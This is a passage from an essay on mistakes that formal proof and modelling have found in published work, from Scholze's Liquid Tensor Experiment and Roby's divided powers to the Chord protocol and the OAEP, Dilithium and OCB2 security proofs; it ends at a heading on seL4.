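The sequences with f(x) = 1 form a coset of the subspace where f is zero. Since the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … add up to 1, f(x) cannot exceed the size of x, so every sequence in the coset has size at least 1. Setting the first N entries to 1/(1 − 2⁻ᴺ) and the rest to 0 gives a sequence in the coset with size 2 for N = 1, 4/3 for N = 2, 8/7 for N = 3, and so on down towards 1. The quotient norm of the coset is therefore 1, but no sequence in it has size exactly 1, because every entry would have to be 1 and that sequence does not tend to 0.

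The usual remedy is to choose a member whose size is at most 1 + ε times the infimum, for some small ε > 0. In the example, a large enough N provides one. The current version of the notes, *Lectures on Analytic Geometry* (Scholze, 2026), explains that this is still not enough when the quotient norm is zero. Then 1 + ε times the norm is also zero, so the proof again needs an exact solution where there may be only approximate ones.

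The same weights also illustrate this case. Let g divide the nth entry of a sequence by 2ⁿ, and let y = (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …). Applying g to a sequence of N ones followed by zeros gives the first N entries of y followed by zeros. These outputs approach y as N grows, so y has distance zero from the set of outputs of g. But y is not itself an output, because only (1, 1, 1, …) would give it, and that sequence is not in the space.

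The repair uses restriction, which was already available in the proof. Suppose that, in the example, restricting a sequence also divides its nth entry by 2ⁿ. Then y becomes (1/4, 1/16, 1/64, …), which is g applied to (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …), a sequence that tends to 0. The general argument in the notes takes a sequence of better and better approximate solutions. Their restrictions get closer and closer to one another, so they converge to an exact solution of the restricted problem. This requires one additional restriction, which makes the constant in the result larger.

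In a progress report of June 2021, *Half a year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, Scholze wrote that an informal check would probably have overlooked this point, and that it was just the type of oversight he had been worried about. The reason may be that the notes introduce the lemmas as standard results whose proofs need only some bookkeeping of constants. An expert will supply the standard proofs from memory, and those proofs contain no norms, so whether an infimum is attained never comes up. In Lean, a user cannot pick an element of minimal size without first proving that one exists.

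### Other faults and false alarms

Scholze mentions two more problems in his report. One was in the third hypothesis of Lemma 9.6, now Proposition 9.6, which arranges complexes in a grid and deduces a bound for the first row from bounds for the others. In the current notes, the hypothesis requires that a certain map can be computed from an element's restriction alone, and that its size is at most ε times the size of that restriction. The induction passes to a quotient and picks a representative of nearly minimal size. The map must act on this representative, even though it may not be the restriction of anything. The other problem was some imprecision around Proposition 8.17, in the preceding lecture. Scholze described both problems briefly and said that the correction had been quick.

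On the severity scale, the infimum and the third hypothesis count as repairable errors, and the imprecision was probably less serious. Scholze did not regard them as harmless, however. The proof might have collapsed if a repair had required constants very different from the ones he had claimed. In March 2021, in the chat thread *thm95.homotopy*, he had named the choice of constants as the only remaining source of error he could see.

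Some difficulties came from the formalization and not from the notes, so counting every obstacle as an error in the original proof would overstate the number of errors. In the thread on truncation, Commelin could not make the induction in 9.6 work and thought that the step looked "fishy". He was right about his own version, in which he tried to deduce something about the start of a complex after discarding the start. Scholze found the missing assumption in the notes, which Commelin had lost while spreading the argument over four Lean files. In another case, described in *9.5 => 9.4 pain* (2021), a lemma became unprovable because a general-purpose construction in Lean did not preserve norms, and replacing it with an explicit one solved the problem.

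The experiment also provides little evidence about journal refereeing, because its source was a set of lecture notes that no journal had reviewed. It instead tested an expert's confidence in a proof. Scholze was right to believe the theorem and to suspect the details, some of which were wrong. But he chose this proof because he doubted it, so it doesn't represent the many proofs whose authors have no doubts.

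### What the team learned about the proof

In his 2022 talk *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, Commelin said that his attempts to understand the proof on paper "all failed dramatically". Scholze had a similar problem when looking for the proof, because he could not keep all the objects in his head at once. Lean keeps track of them, so a contributor can concentrate on one lemma at a time.

This way of working led to a simpler proof. The original relied on Breen–Deligne resolutions, which replace a group by a chain of more manageable ones, and whose existence depends on homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. Commelin wrote down the properties that the argument actually used and found an easier object that has them. It turned out to be closely related to a known construction of Saunders Mac Lane's. Its first map sends a pair (a, b) to

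[a + b] − [a] − [b],

where the brackets are formal symbols, so that the expression does not cancel to zero. Strictly speaking this is not a resolution, but the team showed that it is close enough: if all the Ext groups vanish for Mac Lane's complex, they vanish for the original group. The Lean community knew of no earlier statement of that lemma in the literature. The current version of the notes has adopted Commelin's suggestion.

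The formalization also made the constants explicit. Scholze now reports formal verification that the k produced by the proof grows doubly exponentially with m, the number of steps along the complex that the bound must cover. Repeatedly taking fourth powers gives this type of growth, as in the sequence k, k⁴, k¹⁶, k⁶⁴.

Most interestingly, Scholze learned from the formalization why the proof works. The proof passes from real numbers to series with integer coefficients, and in the challenge he had wondered whether this detour was necessary or merely reflected his habits as a number theorist. He saw the reason for it in the part of the formalization that required Gordan's lemma, a result in convex geometry about integer solutions of linear inequalities.

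At a crucial point the proof has to cut an element of size c into N pieces of size about c/N. Dividing by N does not achieve this when p′ is less than 1. If p′ = 1/2, half of a number still has about 71% of its size. The proof therefore represents real numbers by series such as

a₁T + a₂T² + a₃T³ + …,

with integer coefficients, which become real numbers when T = 1/2. The size of a series is |a₁|r + |a₂|r² + |a₃|r³ + …, where r = (1/2)^p′. A coefficient of 7 now counts exactly seven times as much as a coefficient of 1, so splitting it into 3, 2 and 2 gives three pieces of nearly a third of the size. Integers do not always divide evenly, but the leftover units can be shared out so that no piece exceeds c/N by more than a fixed amount, however large c is. Gordan's lemma extends this to the more complicated lattices that appear in the induction. In this way a problem about non-convex spaces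 over the real numbers becomes a convex problem over the integers. Scholze had written a correct proof in outline without realizing that this was what it did.

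## Published results tested by formalization, from a Morse lemma to divided powers

Unlike Scholze, most formalizers start with a published result, usually one already in use, and expect it to be right. Formalizers found problems in three such results, including a theorem that was false as published. Two much larger projects, on the four colour theorem and the odd order theorem, reported almost no problems.

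### A bound for the Morse lemma

In a hyperbolic space, triangles are thin, meaning that every point on one side is within a fixed distance δ of another side. The simplest example is a tree, a network without loops, where δ is 0. A quasi-geodesic is a path that may wander and change speed within limits. If a traveller on it takes time t to get from one point to another, the distance between the points is between t/λ − c and λt + c, where λ and c are constants. The Morse lemma bounds how far a quasi-geodesic in a hyperbolic space can stray from the shortest route between its ends.

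Any correct bound on how far the path can stray must grow at least as fast as λ², as an example on a tree shows. Suppose a traveller leaves the main road, runs up a side branch and returns to the junction after time t. The detour starts and ends at the same point, so t/λ − c can be at most 0, and t can be at most λc. Travelling at speed λ for half of that time takes the traveller λ²c/2 up the branch. With λ = 10 and c = 1, that is 50 units from the road.

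In *A quantitative version of the Morse lemma and ideal boundary fixing quasiisometries*, Shchur (2011) claimed a bound that grows no faster than this, apart from constants. The proof uses the point of the path farthest from the shortest route. A path far from that route has to be very long relative to the progress it makes along the route, so a path that strayed too far would be too long to be a quasi-geodesic.

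Sébastien Gouëzel found an error in this argument when he tried to formalize it in Isabelle. He and Shchur published a correction together, and the theorem survived. Avigad (2023) describes the repair as "nontrivial" in *Mathematics and the formal turn*. The lemma without explicit constants was already well established, so the error affected only people who needed λ² itself. They included Shchur, whose paper goes on to study maps that distort distances in a similar way and leave the space's boundary at infinity fixed.

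### Divided powers and the Fermat project

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project to formalize a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. He presented the plan in April 2024 in *On the ingredients for Fermat*. When he gave a progress talk in June 2025, a five-year research grant had been running for just over eight months. People write the proofs, and much of the early work went into theories that a number theorist would cite. One is crystalline cohomology, which depends on divided powers and is a tool for studying equations in arithmetic where some prime p counts as zero.

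The nth divided power of x is meant to behave like xⁿ/n!. When p counts as zero, so does p!, and nobody can divide by it. The way out is to forget the division and ask for operations γₙ that obey the same rules. For example, (x²/2)²/2 equals x⁴/8, which is 3 times x⁴/24, so the operations must satisfy

γ₂(γ₂(x)) = 3γ₄(x).

The rule contains only whole numbers, so it makes sense in any ring. Such rules restrict which elements can have divided powers. For example, x² must equal 2γ₂(x), so in a ring where 2 = 0, any element with divided powers must square to zero.

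The theory therefore needs a universal construction, which starts from any module (a generalization of a vector space) and freely adds the divided powers of its elements. Adding symbols for these powers is easy, but it is hard to show that the operations extend consistently to every sum and product of those symbols. The standard source for this was a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby. While formalizing the theory in Lean, Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández found that the proof of a lemma the paper relied on did not work.

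This was a real obstacle for the Lean library, because Lean's kernel checks the proof itself, whatever the theory's reputation. It had little effect on the subject, since Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had given another proof in their book on crystalline cohomology, which could be used instead. Specialists had been using the theory since the 1970s and were sure that a false foundation would have led to contradictory results. There is also a more direct reason to expect the construction to work, which is that for a free module over the integers, one can divide by n! inside the rational numbers and check every rule there by ordinary algebra. Roby's lemma was part of extending this to modules in general.

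I would put the case near the border between a gap and a repairable error, because the written proof failed but the result about divided powers held. In the abstract of the talk *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard (2025) listed "some old mathematics which we've poked holes in" among the unexpected consequences of the work.

The project was still under way when *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard, 2026) set out plans for the year and discussed how AI might help. A few months later, Anthropic used an AI model to formalize the theorem by an older route, the 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, as Buzzard reported in the Xena blog post *FLT*.

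### A stability theorem in particle physics

The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a field with two complex components. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second. Its potential energy V must have a lower limit, because otherwise the model has no state of lowest energy. Physicists call this condition stability. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, published in 2006 by Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, gave a criterion for stability and became a standard reference.

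They describe the two fields by their overall size K and by a vector k, of length at most 1, which records how the fields compare with each other. If k is thought of as a direction, the potential is

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k),

where J₂ and J₄ come from the quadratic and quartic terms of the potential. The 2006 criterion was that V is stable exactly when every direction k has either J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

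This is correct for a single direction. As K grows, the K² term dominates if it is positive, and if it is zero, the other term must not be negative. But this shows only that each direction has its own lower limit, while stability needs one limit that works for all directions. Scholze had worried about the same kind of error, in which a constant depends, unnoticed, on something chosen after it.

Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, gives a potential with

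J₂(k) = k₂ and J₄(k) = (1 − k₁)².

J₄ is never negative, and it vanishes only when k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ is then 0, so J₂ is 0 as well and the criterion holds. Now take k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) for a small angle θ. The lowest value of V in that direction is

−J₂²/(4J₄) = −¼ cot²(θ/2).

At θ = 0.1 this is about −100, and V reaches it at K ≈ 2,000. At θ = 0.01 it is about −10,000, and V reaches it at K ≈ 2 million. The potential is bounded below in every direction, but its minimum falls without limit as θ shrinks, so testing one direction at a time will never reveal that the potential has no overall lower bound.

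Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that this potential meets the criterion and is unstable. Theorem 1 of the 2006 paper reworks the criterion into a form that is easier to calculate with. Tooby-Smith argues that the theorem is false for the same reason, but did not formalize that argument. The original authors have since revised their paper, thanking Tooby-Smith for pointing out a missing condition. In the borderline case, which they call marginal, they now also require a single constant C such that J₂² ≤ C·J₄ wherever J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive. The counterexample fails this test because J₂²/J₄ is cot²(θ/2), which has no upper limit. In the revised Theorem 1, the marginal case depends on the extra condition.

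The theorem as printed in 2006 was false, whereas Flyspeck and the Liquid Tensor Experiment turned up no fatal errors. The error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the quartic term, for which the paper's conclusions stand. Tooby-Smith expects no large effect on later results.

The case is worrying more because of how the paper was chosen than because of the error's consequences. Tooby-Smith was adding standard results to Physlib, a Lean library for physics, and picked this paper because it was written in a mathematical style and seemed unlikely to contain an error. It was among the first physics research papers that anyone had tried to formalize. One paper is not enough to estimate an error rate, but Tooby-Smith's choice, unlike Scholze's, was biased against finding an error.

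### A slip in a new preprint

In October 2023 Terence Tao formalized one of his own papers, which was less than a month old. The formalization shows what a careful author can miss before referees and readers have had much chance to find mistakes.

Tao (2023) studied the averages sₖ of all products of k different numbers from a list of n real numbers. When none of the numbers is negative, a classical inequality of Maclaurin's says that s₁, s₂^(1/2), s₃^(1/3) and so on never increase. Negative numbers break this. For the list 1, 1, −1, −1, both s₁ and s₃ are 0, but s₂ is −1/3 and s₄ is 1. One small average therefore gives no control over the later ones. Tao proved that two small averages in a row do: for 1 ≤ k < l ≤ n,

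|sₗ|^(1/l) ≤ C · max( (l/k)^(1/2) |sₖ|^(1/k), (l/(k+1))^(1/2) |sₖ₊₁|^(1/(k+1)) ).

While formalizing the sixth page in Lean, Tao noticed that the argument used the expression

½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)).

When n = 3 and k = 2, the denominator is 0, so the expression is infinite. The argument still works for n ≥ 8, and a direct argument with a worse constant covers smaller n, so Tao repaired the proof by changing some numbers. He called the bug small but non-trivial, and otherwise found only very small typos.

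The mistake resembles the missing word "nonempty" in the claim about greatest elements, since the general argument is fine but fails in an extreme case that is easy to overlook. Lean requires the user to prove that a denominator isn't zero before cancelling it or relying on its sign, so such cases tend to surface. The formalization took Tao perhaps a hundred hours over a month and also produced an explicit value for the constant, C = 160e⁷, or about 175,000.

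### The four colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and its error went unnoticed for ten years. Kempe imagined a smallest map that needs five colours. Counting borders shows that it must contain a region with at most five neighbours. Erasing part of that region's border gives a smaller map, for which four colours are enough. The task is then to free a colour for the region. With five neighbours, this may mean swapping two colours throughout a connected patch of the map, then swapping another pair in a second patch. Kempe missed that the first swap can change the second patch.

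Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found a correct proof of the four color theorem in 1976. They used groups of regions instead of a single region, and checked about a billion cases by computer. They also checked about 10,000 cases by hand, and readers later found several small errors in these. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had fully and independently checked even the part meant for human readers. In 1995 they published a simpler proof that used 633 groups and computer programs for both sets of cases.

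Georges Gonthier, then at Microsoft Research, completed a formal proof of the Four Colour Theorem in 2005 using Rocq. He started from the 1995 version and, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, reports no error in its mathematics. He kept the catalogue, the 32 rules used to show that every possible counterexample contains one of the groups, and the method of searching through the cases. But he writes that "most of the proofs are largely our own". His program for checking the groups and his method of turning a map in the plane into a finite combinatorial object were new.

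Gonthier bypassed at least one step of the 1995 proof instead of testing it. That proof relied on a "folklore" theorem to show that when the central part of a group of regions appears in a map, the surrounding ring of regions appears properly too. Gonthier's *Formal Proof* describes a simpler check and a new proof that this check is enough.

The catalogue passed a severe test, because a group that did not work as required would have failed the check and a missing group would have left a case open. The surrounding prose was tested much less severely. Gonthier wrote his own argument, so a faulty step in the prose could have disappeared without anyone noticing.

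### The odd order theorem

By the odd order theorem, every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which roughly means it can be assembled from commutative pieces. Walter Feit and John Thompson's 1963 proof filled an entire issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. Group theorists spent the following decades simplifying it. Bender and Glauberman rewrote one half as a book in 1994, and an English edition of Peterfalvi's version of the other half appeared in 2000.

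Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues did follow the text in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*. Over six years they turned about 250 pages of the two books into some 40,000 lines of formal proof, going back to the arguments of 1963 in a few places. They say only that they "had to correct or rephrase a few arguments", without specifying which ones or how many needed correcting rather than just rephrasing. They spent far more of their time building the underlying libraries.

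In July 2026 a second project, *odd-order*, formalized the theorem in Lean from the same textbooks. The project is listed on the Lean package site Reservoir, and AI agents wrote nearly all of it. By August it also covered all 470 numbered results in both books, and an audit had compared each formal statement with the printed one, clause by clause. If a result were false as printed, a faithful translation of it could not be proved. People have not reviewed all the translations, so some could contain unreported corrections, but the project is still good evidence that the books' numbered statements are sound.

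The formalization is weaker evidence about the printed proofs, since the agents could work around a faulty step. They also consulted comments in the older Rocq files for steps that the textbooks leave out. The project's main textbooks cite the Brauer–Suzuki theorem, but none of them proves one special case of it, and supplying that proof took about 29,000 lines of supporting theory.

### Old proofs and rewritten proofs

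The last two projects may have had good results because both began from polished second-generation texts. This explanation fits the odd order theorem well, but it only partly fits the four colour theorem, because Gonthier used the polished data and replaced most of the prose.

Errors can survive in a proof for decades even when many people use the result. Roby's paper was nearly sixty years old when its lemma failed in Lean, and the Higgs paper had been cited for twenty years. People can use a result without reading its proof, whereas Bender, Glauberman and Peterfalvi had to work out every step of the proof they rewrote. Hales's team found the polygon gap in the same way, while writing the blueprint. Rewriting a proof in full seems to catch much of what formalization catches, at least among the larger faults.

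The comparison is rough because formalizers report their findings unevenly. Tao announced a single slip in public as soon as he found it. Gonthier and colleagues gave one sentence to all the corrections in 250 pages. On the mailing list for Isabelle users, Manuel Eberl and Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, discussed how rarely such findings reach a journal. Paulson thought that a recently published correction might be the first to come out of a proof assistant and appear in the same journal as the original paper. Eberl replied with another case, in which nobody could easily repair the proof and the eventual solution was to prove a stronger statement by a much more complicated argument. He added that almost any formalization of a non-trivial proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases, and called this "at most a slight exaggeration".

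## Reviewed proofs about languages, protocols and cryptography

Eberl was generalizing from experience and gave no count. In 2012 a group of programming-language researchers had come closer to one by testing nine papers from a single conference and finding mistakes in all of them. Theorems in computer science often concern things that people build, such as compilers, networks and encryption schemes. A wrong proof sometimes hides a fault in the thing itself, and it can be hard to tell whether it does until someone has tried to repair the proof.

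### Nine papers from one conference

In *Run Your Research*, Klein, Clements and colleagues (2012) chose nine papers from the 2009 International Conference on Functional Programming. They picked papers that looked suitable for Redex, their own tool for modelling programming languages, so the sample was not random, and a member of the team had written one of the nine. They also included two papers whose authors had already checked much of the work with a proof assistant. They did not really expect to find errors in those two, but hoped to learn something about Redex.

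A Redex user writes down the grammar of a language and the rules for running its programs, and Redex executes them. It is not a proof assistant, so the team tested the papers' claims rather than checking their proofs step by step. They encoded each paper's definitions, ran examples, turned the paper's claims into properties that a computer could test, and generated random inputs to look for counterexamples. A counterexample refutes a theorem, but a theorem can still be false if testing finds none, so a full formalization might have found more errors.

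On average, a model took about 1,200 lines of code, with 66 tests and three or four properties. The team kept no precise record of their hours but estimated that encoding and testing a paper took less time than understanding it. The papers' authors confirmed the errors.

In five of the nine papers, a theorem was false as stated. Klein and colleagues could fix three of these papers but could not find and verify a fix for the other two in a modest amount of time. All five errors are fatal on the severity scale, but the team did not think that any mistake they found invalidated a paper's essential contribution.

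One of the two unrepaired theorems shows how both can be true. It concerned memoization, in which a program stores the results of function calls in a table and looks them up instead of repeating the calls. According to the theorem, whenever a program with a table gets from one state to another, the same program without a table does so too. But the theorem covered every possible table, including wrong ones. If the table lists 7 as the result of doubling 2, the program with the table gets 7 and the program without it gets 4. The claim appears to hold for programs that start with an empty table, which is the case that matters. But the proof is by induction and passes through states where the table is no longer empty, so it needed an explicit condition to rule out wrong entries.

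Another false claim was that translating a program into a certain form and back gives the original program. The translation had no rule for constants, so the claim failed for any program that contained one.

The mistakes in the two papers with machine-checked results were outside the checked parts. The first paper had nearly three pages of figures copied by hand from checked code, and one rule named the wrong construct. The second had machine-checked proofs for every result except those on one topic, and its mistakes were in an example on that topic. All five false theorems were in the other seven papers.

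Five out of nine is a more informative count than the one people remember, nine out of nine, which includes a paper whose mistake was a wrong name in a figure. Neither count gives an error rate for the whole conference, let alone for other fields, because the team chose papers that suited its tool, and nobody knows whether such papers have more or fewer errors than average. Nine papers about programming languages are also not enough to support the team's conclusion that the survey validates the folklore claim that all mathematical papers contain mistakes.

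### The Chord protocol

Chord is a protocol for peer-to-peer networks, in which many machines store data together without a central server. The 2001 paper that introduced it was the fourth most cited in computer science for several years, according to *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016). The 2001 paper's introduction listed "provable correctness" as one of Chord's three distinguishing features.

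Each machine has a number, and the numbers form a circle, with the smallest following the largest. Each member of the network keeps a pointer to its successor (the next member around the circle) and a short list of backups. Machines can join or fail at any time, and routine maintenance repairs the pointers. The protocol is correct if, once joins and failures stop, maintenance always restores a single ring in the right order. Otherwise some members may stay unreachable forever.

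A companion paper listed invariants of the Chord protocol, meaning properties that hold at the start and that every step preserves. Pamela Zave, then at AT&T, restated them as seven precise properties and modelled the protocol in about 100 lines of a language called Alloy. Alloy's analyser searches every possibility up to a small size, here networks of five to eight members. Zave reported in *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (2012) that none of the seven properties was an invariant of the original protocol. A later published version satisfied one of them but was still incorrect. The analyser could not find the counterexamples alone, because a typical one takes 20 events and the analyser could search sequences of fewer than five. Zave worked backwards from the failures by hand and used the analyser to check each sequence.

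The shortest sequence that splits a network starts with two members, 25 and 60, each with a list of two successors. In a ring of two, each member's second successor is itself.

| Stage | List held by 25 | List held by 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of two members | 60, 25 | 25, 60 |
| 31 and 19 have joined | 31, 25 | 19, 60 |
| 31 and 19 have failed | 25 | 60 |

Machine 31 joins between 25 and 60, and machine 19 joins between 60 and 25. Each old member puts its new neighbour first in its list but does not immediately refresh the second entry. Then both newcomers fail, and each old member promotes its second entry, which is itself. The network is now two one-member rings with no pointers between them, so maintenance can never reunite them.

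The same thing can happen in larger rings if a new member joins between every pair of neighbors and all the new members then fail. Each old member then skips its old neighbor and points to the member after it. If the number of old members is even, the ring splits in two. If it is odd, the ring stays whole but in the wrong order. For example, a ring of 0, 18 and 40 ends up running from 0 to 40 to 18.

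Zave's corrected version makes three main changes:

1. A member that adopts a new successor copies that successor's list at the same time. In the example, 25 would have had 60 as its backup when 31 failed.
2. A member checks that another machine is alive before pointing to it.
3. A network starts with at least r + 1 members, where r is the length of the lists. The original started with one. Since r is usually between 2 and 5, the new minimum is between 3 and 6.

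The new invariant has two parts. Every member has a live successor in its list, and at least r + 1 members are "principal", which means that no list skips over them. A member followed by its list makes r + 1 entries. If some member x appeared twice among them, the entries between the two appearances would go all the way round the circle and so include every other principal member. There are at least r of those, so with the two copies of x there would be at least r + 2 entries, more than the r + 1 available. This rules out a member being its own backup, as 25 was.

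Zave's corrected version of Chord also had a flaw. In 2018 Brunel, Chemouil and Tawa found a sequence of events in which a member keeps a pointer to a dead predecessor for ever (*Analyzing the Fundamental Liveness Property of the Chord Protocol*). Zave's invariant did hold, but it was too weak to prove that the repairs always finish. The three proposed that members periodically clear dead predecessors, as in the original Chord papers. Zave confirmed the problems and had to replace part of the hand proof, in an erratum on the web page *How to Make Chord Correct*. The first mechanized proof that Chord repairs itself came in 2019, eighteen years after the protocol was introduced, in *Mechanically Verifying the Fundamental Liveness Property of the Chord Protocol*.

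### What a security proof proves

Cryptographers can rarely prove outright that a scheme is secure. Instead, they use a proof called a reduction, which shows that whoever breaks the scheme can also solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as factoring very large numbers.

Suppose that a program A breaks the scheme. The author of the proof describes a second program B, which receives an instance of the hard problem, disguises it as a public key and runs A against it. When A succeeds, B turns the result into a solution. The conclusion is usually an inequality of the form

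chance that A succeeds ≤ chance that B succeeds + ε,

where ε is a small allowance for things that go wrong along the way. If the problem really is hard, both terms on the right are tiny, so A almost always fails.

A may request decryptions or signatures, as a real attacker might, but B does not have the secret key. B has to fake the answers well enough that A behaves just as it would against the real scheme. Many proofs make this easier by treating a hash function, a public function that scrambles its input, as a table of random values that B can fill in as it goes. In the next two cases, the gap in the proof was in how B faked the answers.

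### OAEP

In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, which builds an encryption scheme from any trapdoor permutation, a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. RSA is the best-known example of such a function. Cryptographers widely believed that OAEP was safe even from attackers who can get other ciphertexts decrypted and adapt each request to the previous answers. In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Shoup found a gap in the proof behind this belief and proved that no standard reduction could fill it.

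OAEP pads a message m with zeros and combines it with a random string r, using two hash functions G and H:

s = G(r) ⊕ (m, 00…0)

t = H(s) ⊕ r

The symbol ⊕ adds strings bit by bit without carrying, so adding the same string twice cancels it. The ciphertext is the permutation applied to s and t together. When A requests a decryption, B searches the values that A has looked up in G. If none of them fits, B rejects the ciphertext, on the grounds that A was very unlikely to have got the zeros right by chance.

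For some permutations, A can produce a valid ciphertext without relying on luck. Suppose the permutation leaves s readable and scrambles only t, and anyone can turn a scrambled t into a scrambled t ⊕ d for any d. It is still hard to reverse, because t stays hidden. Given a ciphertext, A can add a string δ to the message part of s, giving s′, and then add H(s) ⊕ H(s′) to the hidden t. The new pair has the same r and the zeros are intact, so the new ciphertext is valid. It decrypts to m ⊕ δ, which reveals m. A never looked up G(r), so B would have wrongly rejected the decryption request.

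*RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2000) provided a new proof by the time Shoup's paper reached its conference. The proof assumes that an attacker cannot recover even s, which is false for the permutation above but equivalent to the usual assumption for RSA. Standard methods still could not prove the general theorem, but the scheme was proved secure with RSA, which is how people used it. Researchers found the error and repaired the proof by hand, about seven years after the original was published.

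### Dilithium

Dilithium is a digital signature scheme that should withstand quantum computers. NIST, the US standards body, selected it and three other schemes from 69 candidates. To sign a message m, the signer generates a random commitment w, computes a challenge c = H(w, m) with a hash function H, and uses the secret key to compute a response z. Some responses would leak information about the key, so the signer discards them and tries again with a new w. Cryptographers call this method Fiat–Shamir with aborts.

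In the proof, B fakes a signature by generating w, c and z together and then writing c into the table for H as the entry for (w, m). The earlier proofs did this only for successful attempts and treated the result as equivalent to real signing, but the two differ slightly. Suppose half of all challenges lead to an abort. In real signing, the table entry for a discarded attempt is always a challenge that caused an abort. In the faked version, that entry is blank, so an attacker who looks it up later gets a fresh random challenge, which is acceptable half the time. Acceptable challenges are therefore slightly too common in the table. An attacker would have to guess a discarded w to notice this, which is very unlikely, but ε has to include that probability and the earlier proofs left it out.

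Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues found the gap while trying to formalize a variant of a 2018 proof, and reported it in *Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium* (2023). Another group found it independently. A 2012 paper had the same gap, though its final bound was loose enough to remain correct. The gap had no simple patch. The new proof adds an intermediate stage in which B writes an entry for every attempt, successful or not, which removes the bias. The proof then deletes the entries for failed attempts and bounds the chance that the attacker ever looks one up.

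The new bound is weaker than the one in the 2018 paper, but Dilithium had enough margin to keep its claimed security level with the same parameters, so only the proof had failed. Barbosa and colleagues warned on NIST's public forum that many other papers might have the same gap, and asked authors to check.

They also mechanized their proof in about 6,000 lines of EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, but only for attackers who query H classically. The proof for attackers with quantum access to H, the kind Dilithium is designed to resist, remained on paper because EasyCrypt could not yet handle it. The two proofs have the same overall structure, which is reassuring but does not verify the one on paper.

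Barbosa and colleagues argue that formal verification would have exposed the gap earlier, and people now apply it sooner. *Formally verifying Kyber Episode V* presents a machine-checked security proof of ML-KEM, the encryption scheme that NIST was standardizing alongside Dilithium. VCVio's *Fiat-Shamir-with-aborts transform* formalizes the signing method in Lean. *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers modelled drafts of TLS 1.3, which secures most web traffic, and found a weakness in authentication while the designers could still change the design. A similar analysis of the 5G phone standard found that an attacker could have one customer's usage billed to another.

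### OCB2

OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption, which keeps messages secret and lets the recipient detect tampering. Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and it became part of an ISO standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker who obtains the encryption of one suitable message can forge another.

The simplest forgery takes only a few lines. Let E be the cipher with the secret key, and let ℓ be a fixed code for the length of a full block. Let L be a secret value that depends on a number sent with each message, which the attacker reuses. The multiples of L obey an arithmetic in which 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. A message of two blocks, M₁ and M₂, becomes

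C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M₁)

C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ ℓ)

and a message of one block, M, becomes

C = M ⊕ E(2L ⊕ ℓ), with the tag E(6L ⊕ M).

The recipient recomputes the tag and rejects the message if it does not match.

The attacker obtains the encryption of a two-block message with M₁ = ℓ, so that C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ ℓ). The attacker then sends the single block C₁ ⊕ ℓ. The recipient decrypts it to 2L ⊕ ℓ and expects the tag E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ ℓ), which is E(4L ⊕ ℓ). The attacker cannot compute E but already has this value as C₂ ⊕ M₂, so the forgery passes.

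The proof failed because OCB2 breaks the restrictions under which one of its components had been proved secure. OCB2 uses the same mask, 2L, to compute both C₁ and C, but adds it again after encryption only for C₁. Anyone formalizing the proof would have had to show that the restrictions held at every use of the component. In a longer paper of the same title, Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) extended the attack to forge messages of the attacker's choice and recover full plaintexts, and reported that ISO was removing OCB2 from its standards. The attacks do not work on the related schemes OCB1 and OCB3.

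### Whether the mistakes are trivial

Critics of Zave's work replied that Chord's flaws were either so obvious that every programmer fixes them or extremely unlikely to cause trouble. David Wetherall, who wrote the public review printed with Zave's 2012 paper, also doubted that the flaws mattered much in practice, since real systems must survive worse faults and may have other ways to repair a broken ring. These objections are fair for some of the counterexamples. For example, splitting a thousand-member ring in the way described above would take a thousand newcomers, all failing at the wrong moment.

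But another of Zave's counterexamples needs only one newcomer, in a ring of any size. The newcomer joins, registers with the member ahead of it, and fails. The member behind it then adopts it as a successor without checking that it is alive. Zave also pointed to published code that still contained some of the obvious flaws. Developers at Amazon said the Chord findings had convinced them to use formal methods on their own distributed systems.

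The reply is partly right about the nine conference papers, since an expert would correct several of the mistakes without noticing. Klein and colleagues answer that a misprint can confuse readers who depend on the formal model to understand a paper. One of them would have considered himself an expert reviewer for one of the papers, but he couldn't follow its informal explanation until he had studied the model. Another paper's main theorem passed random testing, but the team's examples showed that its design ran forever in a situation where it should have stopped, and the released software had the same fault.

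In cryptography, the argument that a failure is unlikely is much weaker, because attackers deliberately look for unlikely cases. It is also hard to tell from the size of a gap in a proof how serious it is. The bias in the Dilithium proof looked harmless, and it was. But when Inoue and Minematsu were rereading the OCB2 proof for educational purposes, they noticed what seemed to be a tiny gap. They believed the scheme was secure and tried several times to repair the proof, but found forgeries instead. Less than three weeks after they published, another researcher announced a way to recover whole messages.

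## The seL4 operating system kernel

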